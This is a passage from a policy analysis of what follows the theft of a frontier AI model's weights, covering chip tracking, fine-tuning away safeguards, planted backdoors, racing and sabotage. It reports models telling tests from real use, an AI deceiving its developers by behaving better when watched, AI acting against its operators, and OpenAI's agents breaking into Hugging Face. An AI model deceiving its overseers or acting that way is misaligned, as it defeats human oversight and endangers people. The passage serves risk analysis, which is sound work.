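Chip tracking could limit the number of running copies much more easily than it could prevent all use. The small group in the table needs 24 chips, about one in every 700,000 in the world. It could rent them from any of the 75 providers in Sarı's survey. To a provider, it would probably look like a business running a large open-weight model, which would give little reason for suspicion. A group that wanted thousands of copies would need tens of thousands of chips, and few providers could supply so many without knowing who the customer was.

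Recent smuggling shows that small numbers of chips are hard to catch. C4ADS (2026), which researches illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Sellers hid the chips inside much larger contracts. Fifty-six chips with enough memory could run seven copies of the 1.05-trillion-parameter model.

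Enforcement works better against larger flows of chips. According to 80,000 Hours, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80% after Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips. New chips are also easier to track than old ones, since one Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of the chips in American data centres.

Rented chips are the largest gap in American export controls, which restrict sales of the best chips to Chinese companies but generally let the same companies rent them abroad. According to 80,000 Hours, four Chinese engineers who had rented about 300 servers in Malaysia flew there in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. The weights of a 1.05-trillion-parameter model would fit on a single drive. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government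 can't know how China uses computing power unless providers have to identify their customers.

A state hiding a theft might avoid foreign data centres, because the owner or a foreign intelligence service could discover the model there. Having only the chips at home would matter a great deal in a competition with the United States, where the project might run seven or more copies for every one of the thief's, but less for an attack that needs only a few hundred copies.

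A worldwide project would try to control chips everywhere, and it might lose that control at the same time as the weights. A government that stole the model would already have decided to break the agreement, so it might also expel the inspectors and seize the data centres on its territory. If China did this with the chips it has now, it could run up to 200,000 copies as soon as its engineers had the software ready. The other members could stop selling it new chips, but the seized chips would keep working for years.

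Partial control would still help. If inspectors had removed 99% of those 1.6 million chips before the theft, the remaining 16,000 could run only about 2,000 copies, though that would still be more than enough to attack many organisations at once.

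## How could one theft lead to many critical attempts?

A critical attempt is a deployment that may leave no chance to correct a mistake. Even a single holder of a stolen model can add a great deal to this danger by making the model more capable. Starting another copy of a model that already works safely adds little, so although a state with enough chips could run thousands of copies, that would not amount to thousands of critical attempts.

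The idea of a critical attempt comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that people must get AI safety right on the "first critical try" at running an AI with a dangerous level of intelligence, because an unsafe AI at that level would kill everyone. His examples include an AI permitted to build molecular machines, an AI that gets onto the internet without permission and pays a person to assemble them, and an AI that hacks enough computers to build something smarter than itself. Nobody deliberately releases the AI in the last two cases, so a critical attempt can begin during a laboratory test. A stolen copy of the weights, however, does not begin one until someone runs it.

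### From copy to critical attempt

Someone who has the weights can run the model as it is, fine-tune it, train it further to make it more capable, or use it to build a successor.

Running the stolen model unchanged may add no critical attempts. If the model is below the dangerous level, mistakes with it can do harm, but people will be able to correct them. If it is above that level and the project has already deployed it safely, twenty companies using unchanged copies for office work are repeating what has already worked. But a cautious project might hold back its most capable model for a year of testing, and anyone who stole and ran it during that year might make the first critical attempt.

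Running a dangerous model without the project's supervision would also be a new attempt, even if the weights were identical. *AGI Ruin* compares an AI doing something powerful enough to matter with a nuclear core, which is safe only while people actively maintain certain properties of its design. The project's staff may watch what the model does, limit its tools and stand ready to shut it down, but a thief gets only the model.

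Some holders would also change the weights without meaning to change the model's behaviour. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that compressing a model to save memory can weaken its built-in protections but leave its performance intact, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). A holder who saw that the model still worked well might never check whether it had become less safe.

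| What the holder does | When this starts a new critical attempt |
|---|---|
| Runs the model as it is | When the model is above the dangerous level and nobody has yet run it safely in similar conditions |
| Fine-tunes it | When someone first runs the changed model, if it is above the dangerous level |
| Trains it further | When the model first crosses the dangerous level, possibly during training or testing |
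| Uses it to build a successor | When someone first runs a successor above the dangerous level, and again for each later one |

The number of critical attempts can therefore be smaller or larger than the number of holders. A hundred companies might hold the weights without making any attempt, while one state with the weights might make three by building three successors in a row.

The project's safety work may not carry over to a more capable version. *AGI Ruin* argues that some problems appear only at high levels of intelligence, and that others come back after developers have apparently fixed them at a lower level. A thief who trained the model further would have to find these problems in a system somebody else designed.

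### What fine-tuning does to safeguards

Open-weight models provide the best evidence of what happens when outsiders change a model, and it is mostly discouraging. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples was enough to undo a model's safety training. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident, even when the new training data is harmless and widely used. The gap in dangerous capabilities between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them tends to widen as models get larger.

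Outsiders often remove the safeguards from open-weight models. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel count thousands of models on Hugging Face that someone has deliberately stripped of every safeguard. Hundreds are versions of gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025.

Safeguards last longer when developers leave dangerous material out of the training data, because fine-tuning can't bring back knowledge the model never had. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites evidence that this is ten times more effective at preventing harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training. However, someone running the model can still give it the missing information. The method also works better for narrow subjects, such as dangerous viruses, than for general ability. A project that wants its model to do AI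 research can't leave that subject out of the training data, and a thief would need the model's skill at AI research to build a successor.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become. Bengio and colleagues write that OpenAI reported the altered versions stayed below the company's threshold for high capability. This result is reassuring mainly because gpt-oss was not capable enough to be very dangerous even without safeguards. A stolen model years ahead of all others probably would be.

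These findings apply only loosely to a model from a security-minded project. Most of them concern whether a model refuses harmful requests from its users, but a critical attempt can also go wrong because the model acts against the people running it. A model that has lost its refusals might still be loyal to its operators, and the studies do not establish how often models lose both.

If the project expected a theft, it could also use training methods that try to make removing the safeguards as hard as retraining the model. Tse and colleagues report that these methods are promising but not yet reliable. A project that trusted its security might instead rely on confinement and monitoring, and build fewer safeguards into the weights than a developer who planned to publish its weights.

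Even good test results would leave some doubt, because models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. An experiment in which safeguards fail is therefore stronger evidence than one in which they appear to survive.

Someone who buys stolen weights might also unknowingly run a model that differs from the one the project tested. Help Net Security reports that Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise users to check a cryptographic signature that shows whether a file matches the original, since testing a model's behaviour cannot prove that nobody has altered it. A buyer of stolen weights can hardly ask the project to confirm that they are genuine.

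### The chance that at least one attempt fails

The formula for the chance of at least one theft also works for critical attempts. If each of $N$ independent attempts has a chance $p$ of failing, the chance that none fails is $(1-p)^N$, so the chance of at least one failure is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of failing, a number invented for illustration. The chance of at least one failure in twenty attempts is then $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or about 33%, and it passes 50% at 35 attempts. For twenty attempts to carry a total risk of only 2%, each would need a failure chance of about 0.1%, so every holder would have to be about twenty times as safe as the project.

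The effect of a theft depends heavily on $p$, the chance that a single attempt ends in disaster. At 0.01%, twenty attempts would carry a total risk of about 0.2%. At 95%, the first attempt would almost certainly end in disaster, so the other nineteen would add little to the total risk.

Yudkowsky's view is close to the second case. He writes in *AGI Ruin* that he would accept a powerful AI with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people, and that current methods are not on course to achieve even this. For someone who agrees with him, the point of having a single project is that it can wait until methods improve before making any attempt. One thief who disagreed could make the first attempt and raise the risk from zero to 95%, which is more than any later holder could add.

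### Shared flaws and hurried holders

The formula assumes that failures are independent, but copies of one model share its flaws. If the whole 2% risk came from the chance that the original had a flaw that would make every copy fail, twenty unchanged copies would carry the same 2% risk as one. If the project then deployed the model safely, that would be evidence that the flaw did not exist, which would make the other copies less worrying.

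In practice, part of the risk would be shared and part would be separate. Let $c$ be the chance of a flaw that makes every copy fail, and $q$ the chance that an attempt fails for its own reasons if there is no such flaw. Then

$$P = c + (1-c)\left[1-(1-q)^N\right]$$

If $c$ and $q$ are both about 1%, one attempt still carries a 2% risk, but twenty carry 19% instead of 33%.

Shared flaws lower the chance that anything goes wrong, but they make a failure harder to contain because many copies may fail at once. Tse and colleagues warn of "correlated and cascading failures" when many applications use one open-weight model. The model's developer can release a correction but can't make anyone install it. A project that found a flaw after a theft could likewise fix its own copies but not the thief's.

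Holders who change the model a lot would share fewer of its flaws and add more of their own. Treating failures as linked is therefore most reasonable for holders who run the model unchanged, and they are the least likely to start a critical attempt. If twenty groups each built a successor, their failures would be closer to independent.

Some holders of the weights may also be less careful than the project. *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky 2022, written in 2017) sets out what a project should have in place before it builds AGI. In the discussion below it, Rob Bensinger of MIRI quotes a strategy text that MIRI shared in 2017. That text lists strong operational security, control over who sees the research, trustworthy leadership, a commitment to the common good, a security mindset, enough resources and a heavy emphasis on safety work. It adds that the project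 needs a lead large enough to spend a substantial amount of time on safety, and that no existing project met all these conditions.

A project whose weights are stolen loses most of its lead over whoever took them. According to the MIRI text, making most kinds of AGI safe after building them would probably take several years, if it is possible at all. A project that had planned to wait that long might shorten the delay if it knew that a rival was running the same model.

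The thief would probably be even less able to be careful. The MIRI text says that developers should understand what kind of problem each part of their system is working on, and should change the system only in ways that preserve this understanding. Someone who stole only the weights would lack most of that understanding. A state that stole the weights could still go slowly, and might test the model for years if its leaders feared losing control of it as much as the project did. But they might also expect the project to move ahead with better models, which would give them a reason to hurry.

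If the attempts are independent but have different chances of failing, the formula becomes

$$P = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that attempt $i$ fails. The table compares several cases. All the failure chances are invented.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| The project alone, at 2% | 2% |
| Twenty attempts at 2%, all from a shared flaw | 2% |
| Twenty attempts at 2%, about half from a shared flaw | 19% |
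| Twenty independent attempts at 2% | 33% |
| The project at 2% and one hurried holder at 10% | 12% |
| The project at 2% and three hurried holders at 10% each | 29% |
| The project at 2% and nineteen hurried holders at 10% each | 87% |

Three careless holders add almost as much risk as nineteen careful ones, so a theft that spreads the weights to a few hurried states could be about as dangerous as one that spreads them to many holders who match the project's standards.

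### When others follow the first

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky expects other developers to catch up even without a theft. He estimates that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do so too. Chips are everywhere and methods keep improving, so an attempt will require fewer and fewer resources, and weaker groups will become able to make one. If the leading developers all agree to hold back, they only delay this. In his view, only a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software would prevent it.

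He doesn't explain how he arrived at five developers and two years. Two years looks slow, if anything, given that Chinese companies now trail by about half a year. A worldwide project that controlled chips and training would be an attempt at the kind of halt he has in mind. Theft would undo part of that halt, because a thief would have a model of the same quality without waiting for cheaper chips or better methods.

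Yudkowsky thinks the first developer must use its AI for a "pivotal act", an action powerful enough to prevent anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. To show roughly how much power this would take, he gives the example of destroying all the graphics chips that AI runs on, though he doesn't recommend it. He also argues that any AI capable of a pivotal act would be dangerous. On this view, the pivotal act is itself a critical attempt. After a theft, the project would have less time to prepare for it and might face an opponent with an equally good model.

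Yudkowsky was more pessimistic still in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, saying that even a handful of cooperating projects, or major governments unwilling to start nuclear wars, could not stop someone else from building AGI and killing everyone "3 months or 2 years later". If he is right, preventing theft would only delay that outcome. Theft matters much more to someone who thinks a single careful project could succeed.

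### The most optimistic holder decides

More holders also make it more likely that somebody tries. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. All the members want what is best for everyone, and each judges independently whether the action is a good idea. If it is a bad idea, most may realise this and do nothing, but it will still happen if one of them is too optimistic.

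In their model, an action has a true value $V^*$, and each member's estimate is $V^*$ plus a random error. A member acts if the estimate is above zero. If $F(x)$ is the chance that an error is at most $x$, the chance that at least one of $N$ members takes a harmful action is

$$P = 1 - F(-V^*)^N$$

This formula has the same form as the one for failed attempts, but it gives the chance that someone makes a harmful attempt at all. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, a single member would go ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one member goes ahead is about 50% with four members and 97% with twenty.

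A real example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859, partly for hunting. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many others could have brought in rabbits before him.

The members of such a group can protect themselves by demanding better evidence before acting. In one version of the model, a member of a pair should act only if the estimate is above 0.54, and a member of a group of four only if it is above 1. But each member needs to know or guess how many others there are. A project that hadn't noticed a theft would still use the standard for someone acting alone.

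Groups can also agree to decide together. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference the following February. Those scientists could talk openly, but someone with secretly stolen weights could not join a similar discussion without admitting to the theft.

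The model may overstate the problem for copies of the same AI. Holders who ran the same tests would see similar results, so their errors would overlap and each extra holder's judgment would be less independent. But someone who takes the trouble to steal the weights probably already believes that using them is worth the risk. Thieves may also care less about the common good than the members in the model do.

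Bostrom and colleagues admit that the historical record does not clearly support their advice to conform. Much progress began with people who ignored the majority, and most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues would presumably have opposed his leak of the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites this admission in arguing against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action too much. The record is also a poor guide to critical attempts because it contains only gambles that humanity survived.

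### How many holders could get that far?

Most people who downloaded a leaked frontier model could do little to make it more capable. Tse and colleagues divide potential users into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced groups comparable to a model's developer. They expect well-resourced groups to pose most of the danger from the largest open-weight models, because running and fine-tuning those models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. Training them further or building a successor takes even more. If the weights leaked to thousands of people, perhaps three or four of them could make a critical attempt.

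This is a good reason not to count each download as an attempt, but it is less reassuring if those three or four are in a hurry. The argument also matters less if the stolen model is already above the dangerous level, because a holder then only has to run it without the project's precautions. A strong team that has changed a model can also publish the result for others to run. Those copies would not be fully independent attempts, because they would share the team's mistakes, but they would spread a flaw that the original model did not have.

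Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they find no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. The Chinese developer Z.AI helped write the framework, and it has an interest in this conclusion because it publishes the weights of its own models. The conclusion may well be true of today's open-weight models, but these have all been close to or behind the frontier, so they provide little evidence about a model that is years ahead of it.

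### Could the project protect everyone else?

After a theft, the project would still have its own copy and its researchers' knowledge, and in many cases far more chips than the thief. It could use its model to find weaknesses in important computer systems before a stolen copy did, or to detect a copy that had escaped its operators. CBS News reports that more than 70 companies made a related argument in a July 2026 letter, saying that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use.

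A good defence could make some failures recoverable, so they would no longer count as critical. With twenty independent attempts that each have a 2% chance of failing, the risk of at least one disaster is 33%. Containing half of all failures would reduce that risk to 18%, and containing nine in ten would reduce it to about 4%.

Whether they could do so is one of the main disagreements. Asya Bergal, writing for the research group AI Impacts, describes a possible scenario in which someone builds safe AGI first, but it can't protect the world from unsafe AGI that others build soon afterwards. She asks how seriously people should take this scenario. Yudkowsky goes further and argues that only an act on the scale of destroying the world's graphics chips would be enough. He assumes that the defence has to prevent every other dangerous AI from being built. If defenders could contain such an AI after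 it appeared, a much less drastic defence would be enough.

### Is there only one chance?

This argument assumes that some failures leave no second chance, which some people dispute. They can point out that failures so far have varied in severity. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for instance, the company could still investigate. If more capable systems also fail in small ways first, developers may learn enough to prevent the large failures.

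In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn from weaker systems, but doubts that they will meet all the important problems in time. One of his examples is an AI that deliberately deceives its developers by behaving better than it otherwise would. He expected this to appear at the level of superintelligence, and perhaps half of the remaining problems to appear even later. Bengio and colleagues report that today's far weaker models can often distinguish a test from real use. This isn't yet deliberate deception, but it suggests that researchers can study some form of the problem before it becomes fatal. It doesn't show that every problem will appear early enough to study.

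Learning from failures also takes time. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) notes that commercial flying now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but that it took 50 years to cut deaths per mile travelled by a factor of roughly 100. The essay warns that AI developers don't have that long.

If a failure still leaves another chance, the number of failures matters more than whether any occur. Twenty attempts, each with a 2% chance of failure, would produce an average of 0.4 failures. Each failure would do damage but might also provide lessons that make later attempts safer. Holders of stolen weights would contribute fewer of these lessons than a legitimate developer, because a thief whose model nearly escaped control would have to reveal the theft to warn anyone else. The next holder might therefore make the same mistake.

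## What would the theft change for misuse, rivalry and concentrated power?

A stolen model can do a great deal of damage while remaining under its holder's control. The holder may use it to break into computer networks, build a weapon or overtake the project that trained it. A theft would also end that project's monopoly on a very powerful technology, which some people might welcome.

### What current models could do for an attacker

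The evidence is clearest for hacking. In an AISI test in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an attack on a simulated network in three of ten attempts. A newer version completed it in six of ten in May. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement, since two equally skilled versions could easily differ that much by chance. But even the lower rate is alarming, because an attacker who matched it against companies with similar networks would get into about 30 of every 100. Real companies may have staff watching for intruders, which would reduce that number.

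The evidence on biological and chemical weapons depends on who is asking for help. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced malicious groups. It also judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's customers use the model with safeguards, but a thief could remove them.

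The evidence on amateurs is more reassuring. In a randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices, AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on the main outcome. However, a trial of this size can easily miss a modest effect. For example, if 5% of participants succeeded without AI and 10% with it, a trial with two groups of about 76 would find a significant difference only about one time in five. The models tested were also about a year older than Mythos 5.

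A state that stole a model would already have scientists and laboratories, so Anthropic's warning applies to it directly. After a public leak, much would depend on what untrained people could do with the model, and the evidence on that is weaker. Both findings are weak evidence about a project's model several years ahead of today's.

### When could defenders keep pace?

If the project gave its model to defenders as soon as it learned of the theft, both sides would have the same tool, and the result would depend on the offence-defence balance, the relative ease of attacking and defending. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how this balance changes when both sides invest more in a conflict. A better AI model has a similar effect to more investment, because each side can find more weaknesses for the same effort.

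In their model of hacking, a system has $N$ undiscovered flaws. The attacker finds $A$ of them and the defender finds $D$, each at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

$$E[S] = A \times \frac{N-D}{N}$$

for values of $A$ and $D$ up to $N$. The table applies this to a system with 100 flaws. The numbers found are invented.

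| Situation | Attacker finds | Defender finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides have older models | 5 | 5 | 4.75 |
| Only the attacker has the stolen model | 60 | 5 | 57 |
| Both have it and use it equally | 60 | 60 | 24 |
| Both have it, but defenders use it much more | 60 | 95 | 3 |

Giving defenders the model cuts usable flaws from 57 to 24, which is still five times as many as before the theft. If both sides keep improving equally, the number of usable flaws peaks when each side finds half of all flaws, then falls. In this example, defenders are better off than before the theft only once each side can find more than 95 of the 100 flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

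Defenders would have two advantages after a theft. The project might have far more chips than the thief, which could put the defenders in the last row of the table. Both sides would also be running the same model, so they would probably find many of the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap helps the defender. In the extreme case, if both found the same 60 flaws, the attacker would have none that the defender didn't know about.

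But finding a flaw doesn't protect users who never install the fix, as WannaCry showed. If users installed only 70% of the fixes in the table's last row, the attacker could use about 20 flaws instead of three. Programmers also keep adding new flaws, so defenders need to find flaws faster than programmers add them.

Many organisations may not use the model at all. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's finding that high investment favours defenders assumes that companies invest in defence. If only the attackers invest, they gain the advantage. A large bank could have engineers checking its software with the model within days of getting access, while a small hospital might have nobody who can do this.

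Some kinds of attack don't follow this pattern, because no amount of investment lets the defender cover every weak point. Garfinkel and Dafoe's example is a ship defending itself against missiles. If each defensive missile has an 80% chance of stopping its target, then with ten missiles on each side, two attacking missiles get through on average, and with a hundred on each side, twenty do. The ship can't build a solid wall of missiles, because they would get in each other's way.

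Biology looks closer to this case than to software, although Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens for future work. A defender can hardly prepare a vaccine for every possible virus. Each vaccine must also be tested, manufactured and distributed, and a better AI model may not speed these steps up much. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable protein-predicting model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that biosecurity currently favours attackers and that AI may increase their advantage.

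If that is right, giving everyone the model would not cancel out the harm from a leak. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that biological attacks and attacks on infrastructure are both hard to defend against, and that a public release may be worse than theft by a rival power. A rival state that started an epidemic would endanger its own cities and could expect retaliation, but these risks might not deter a small group that had downloaded the model.

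### How losing a lead could start a race

A project with a long lead has more time to test its models. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of what happens when that lead shrinks. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score builds powerful AI first. The AI works as intended with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

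A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is its enmity towards the other teams. If $e$ is 0, it doesn't care who wins, and if $e$ is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level of

$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

up to a maximum of 1, where $\Delta$ is its lead in capability over the second team.

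The leader takes as many precautions as it can without making it worthwhile for the second team to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, its safety level is 0.4. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, which would also put its expected payoff below 0.2. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is 0.2, because the leader succeeds with probability 0.4 and the second team values that success at 0.5.

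A theft reduces the lead and may increase the enmity, especially if the victim finds out. The table uses invented values for both to show how much this could matter.

| Situation | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the theft | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Theft halves the lead | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Theft halves the lead and increases enmity | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
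| Theft removes the lead | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 100% |

The last row is too pessimistic for most thefts, because the project would still have its chips and its researchers' knowledge. The model also treats the race as a single event in which every team cares about finishing first. A real government might slow down because it feared losing control of its own AI, even with a rival close behind.

In another way the model is too optimistic, because in it only the winner can cause a disaster. If several holders of stolen weights each built something dangerous, any of them could cause one.

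Armstrong and colleagues also find that more teams usually mean more danger. If capabilities range from 0 to 1, every team knows every team's capability, and enmity is at its maximum, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. They conclude that encouraging teams to merge is the best way to reduce the number of competitors. The same model supports consolidation and shows why theft from a consolidated project would be dangerous, since it could add competitors again.

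More surprisingly, they find that teams are safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 42% if everyone's capabilities are public and zero if nobody knows them. A thief who runs the stolen model learns a great deal about the project's capabilities, but the project learns about its new rival only if it detects the theft.

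Armstrong and colleagues don't analyse a race in which one project wrongly believes it is far ahead. That project would probably keep all its precautions, since it would see no reason to hurry, but it might lose the race. If it discovered the theft, it could improve its security but might also cut its testing short. Detection is still useful, because a project that doesn't know about the first theft can't prevent the second. But the project's leaders would need to decide beforehand how much testing they would still do after a theft.

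### The theft in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about the near future of AI, describes such a theft. OpenBrain, a leading American company, develops Agent-2, which can triple the pace of the company's research on better AI methods. China's leading developer, DeepCent, is about six months behind and has much less computing power.

Chinese leaders in the story have already considered stealing the previous model, Agent-1, but they hesitate because they expect to get only one chance. OpenBrain will notice the theft and improve its security. Waiting would get them a stronger model, but OpenBrain's security may be too good for them by then. In February 2027 they steal Agent-2, and OpenBrain detects it.

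The American government adds soldiers and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. The president authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little immediate damage because China has disconnected its main AI site from outside networks. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan. DeepCent hurries to get Agent-2 running to speed up its own research, and OpenBrain uses thousands of copies of the same model to develop a successor, Agent-3.

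This is fiction, so it is not evidence that governments would react in these ways. It does show that if the stolen model can do AI research, the thief gains its capabilities and can also use it to speed up their own research, so they may continue to catch up after the theft. A project that had kept its best model for internal research would lose the advantage it was relying on to stay ahead.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* describes a variant with three leading American companies. China again steals Agent-2, and the government tightens security at all three. None of them slows down, because any that did would lose to its domestic competitors. A consolidated project wouldn't face that pressure, so it could respond to a theft by slowing down and offering its rival a joint pause, though its government might well prefer to speed up.

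### Could weak security make racing less attractive?

Strong security may also have a downside, because it would give rivals more reason to race. If the loser can easily steal the winner's weights, the winner's lead won't last long, so both sides have less to gain from winning and less to fear from losing.

For example, suppose a state gains 100 points if it alone has the most powerful AI, loses 100 if only its rival has it and gets zero if both have it. Winning is then worth 200 points more than losing. If whoever loses has a 50% chance of stealing the weights immediately, the difference falls to 100.

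Forethought's researchers come to the opposite conclusion about security and racing. They think that preventing China from stealing the weights would effectively increase the American lead, which would probably reduce racing because the United States could then go more slowly. Both effects fit the formula $s = \Delta/e$. Weak security reduces the lead $\Delta$ that a project can count on, but it may also reduce $e$, because a rival's victory is less of a threat if it doesn't last. If both fall by half, the leader takes the same precautions as before.

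Weak security would make the leader more careful only if it reduced the fear of losing by more than it reduced the lead. This could happen early, when governments are still deciding how much to spend. It seems much less likely once the project has a powerful model and is trying to find time to test it, because a theft would take away that time.

Even if weak security did reduce racing, weights that a rival government could steal may also be within reach of other states, and perhaps of criminals who would sell them. Forethought considers strong security more important the more AI makes attack easier than defence, because security keeps dangerous abilities from spreading. A government that wanted to reassure its rival could instead offer it access to the model, and would at least know who had access.

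### The threat of sabotage

A state that fears its rival's AI project could try to stop the project instead of copying its model. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this threat to keep the great powers from racing towards superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that if a state seemed close to an AI that would give it decisive power, its rivals would disable the project, and that each state would hold back because it knows this. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

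The attacks could escalate from secret sabotage to open cyberattacks and finally to physical strikes on data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds attacks on chip supplies and the poisoning of models. It says such threats could become the default even if nobody plans it, and cites the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme during the Second World War and later cyberattacks by the United States and Israel on Iran's.

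If a state steals its rival's weights, both sides have the model, whereas destroying the rival's training run would leave neither with it. Theft may make the thief less desperate to attack, because its rival no longer has a monopoly. It also makes sabotage less useful for the original owner, since disabling the thief's main data centre might leave copies elsewhere.

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, stability would require each side to see what the other is doing and be able to sabotage it. Theft makes both harder, because the original owner doesn't know where the stolen copy is running, and the thief can have a powerful model without a huge, visible training run. If the owner found an intruder in its network, it also might not be able to tell whether the intruder had come to copy the weights or to damage them, and in a crisis it might assume the worst.

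Strong security against theft could make rivalry more dangerous, because the isolation and monitoring that protect weights would also protect the project from secret sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. If a project could defeat the best intelligence services, a frightened rival might have to choose between accepting the project's lead and bombing it.

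In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that a superpower is unlikely to stand by while its rival turns an AI lead into permanent dominance. They argue that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so Hendrycks and Khoja favour measures to make such threats more stable. This is a fair answer to anyone who assumes that a national project could quietly finish its work, but it addresses theft less well, because a state could decide that stealing the model was cheaper and less dangerous than threatening to destroy it.

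A state that belonged to an international project might be less tempted to sabotage it, since it would be attacking something it partly owned. States outside the project would still have the same fears.

### Could a leak break a dangerous monopoly?

So far, losing the weights has looked almost entirely bad. The strongest argument that it could have a benefit comes from people who fear a single project's monopoly. Forethought tentatively thinks that merging Western AI projects would probably be harmful overall, mainly by concentrating power, though its researchers stress their uncertainty.

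Competing developers have a reason to expose each other's misconduct, and their staff understand the technology. They also try to sell good models to as many people as possible. A single project would have no domestic competitors, so it could keep its best models to itself. It would probably also work closely with the government, which would remove another independent centre of power.

At worst, a small group could use the project to seize permanent control. Forethought worries that insiders could give the models secret loyalties, so that they would serve particular people while appearing to serve everyone. With only one project, fewer outsiders would have the skills to discover this. Even if the project's leaders had good intentions, the rest of the world would depend on their goodwill.

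Someone who shared these fears might see a thief as a check on the project's power. Whether that is right depends on who gets the weights.

A secret theft by a rival state would create a second centre of power abroad. That could deter the first state from using its model to dominate the world, much as the Soviet bomb ended the American nuclear monopoly. But it would do little to protect people in either country from abuses of power at home. If a group of American officials planned to use the project's model in a coup, a copy in a Chinese data centre would not help American courts, newspapers or voters stop them. Chinese leaders could also use their copy to strengthen their control at home.

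A criminal who sold the model to a few buyers would spread power a little further, but only to people rich enough to buy it and willing to break the law.

Only a public leak would give wide access. Outsiders could then run the model on a large scale, unless the project had taken over most of the world's AI chips. Companies could build competing services with it. Independent researchers could examine the weights for signs of a secret loyalty, though they couldn't prove there was none.

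This benefit might not last, because a single leak gives the public only one generation of technology, and the project would still have the staff and chips to train a better model. The misuse could last much longer, since people would keep their copies even after the project regained its lead.

A leak could also make the monopoly stricter. The government might respond with more secrecy and tighter control of researchers, or put intelligence officers inside the project, as it does in *AI 2027*. It might also monitor everyone who uses large numbers of chips to find the leaked copies. Each measure has a plausible safety reason but would also give more power to the people who run the project.

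There are better ways to spread access than a leak. Forethought suggests that a project could train the main models and license many companies to fine-tune them and sell access. To keep any developer from getting too far ahead, a government could require each one to sell the weights of older models, trained with a tenth of its best model's effective computing power (a measure that also accounts for better methods). These arrangements would let the project test a model before sharing it and withhold the most dangerous abilities.

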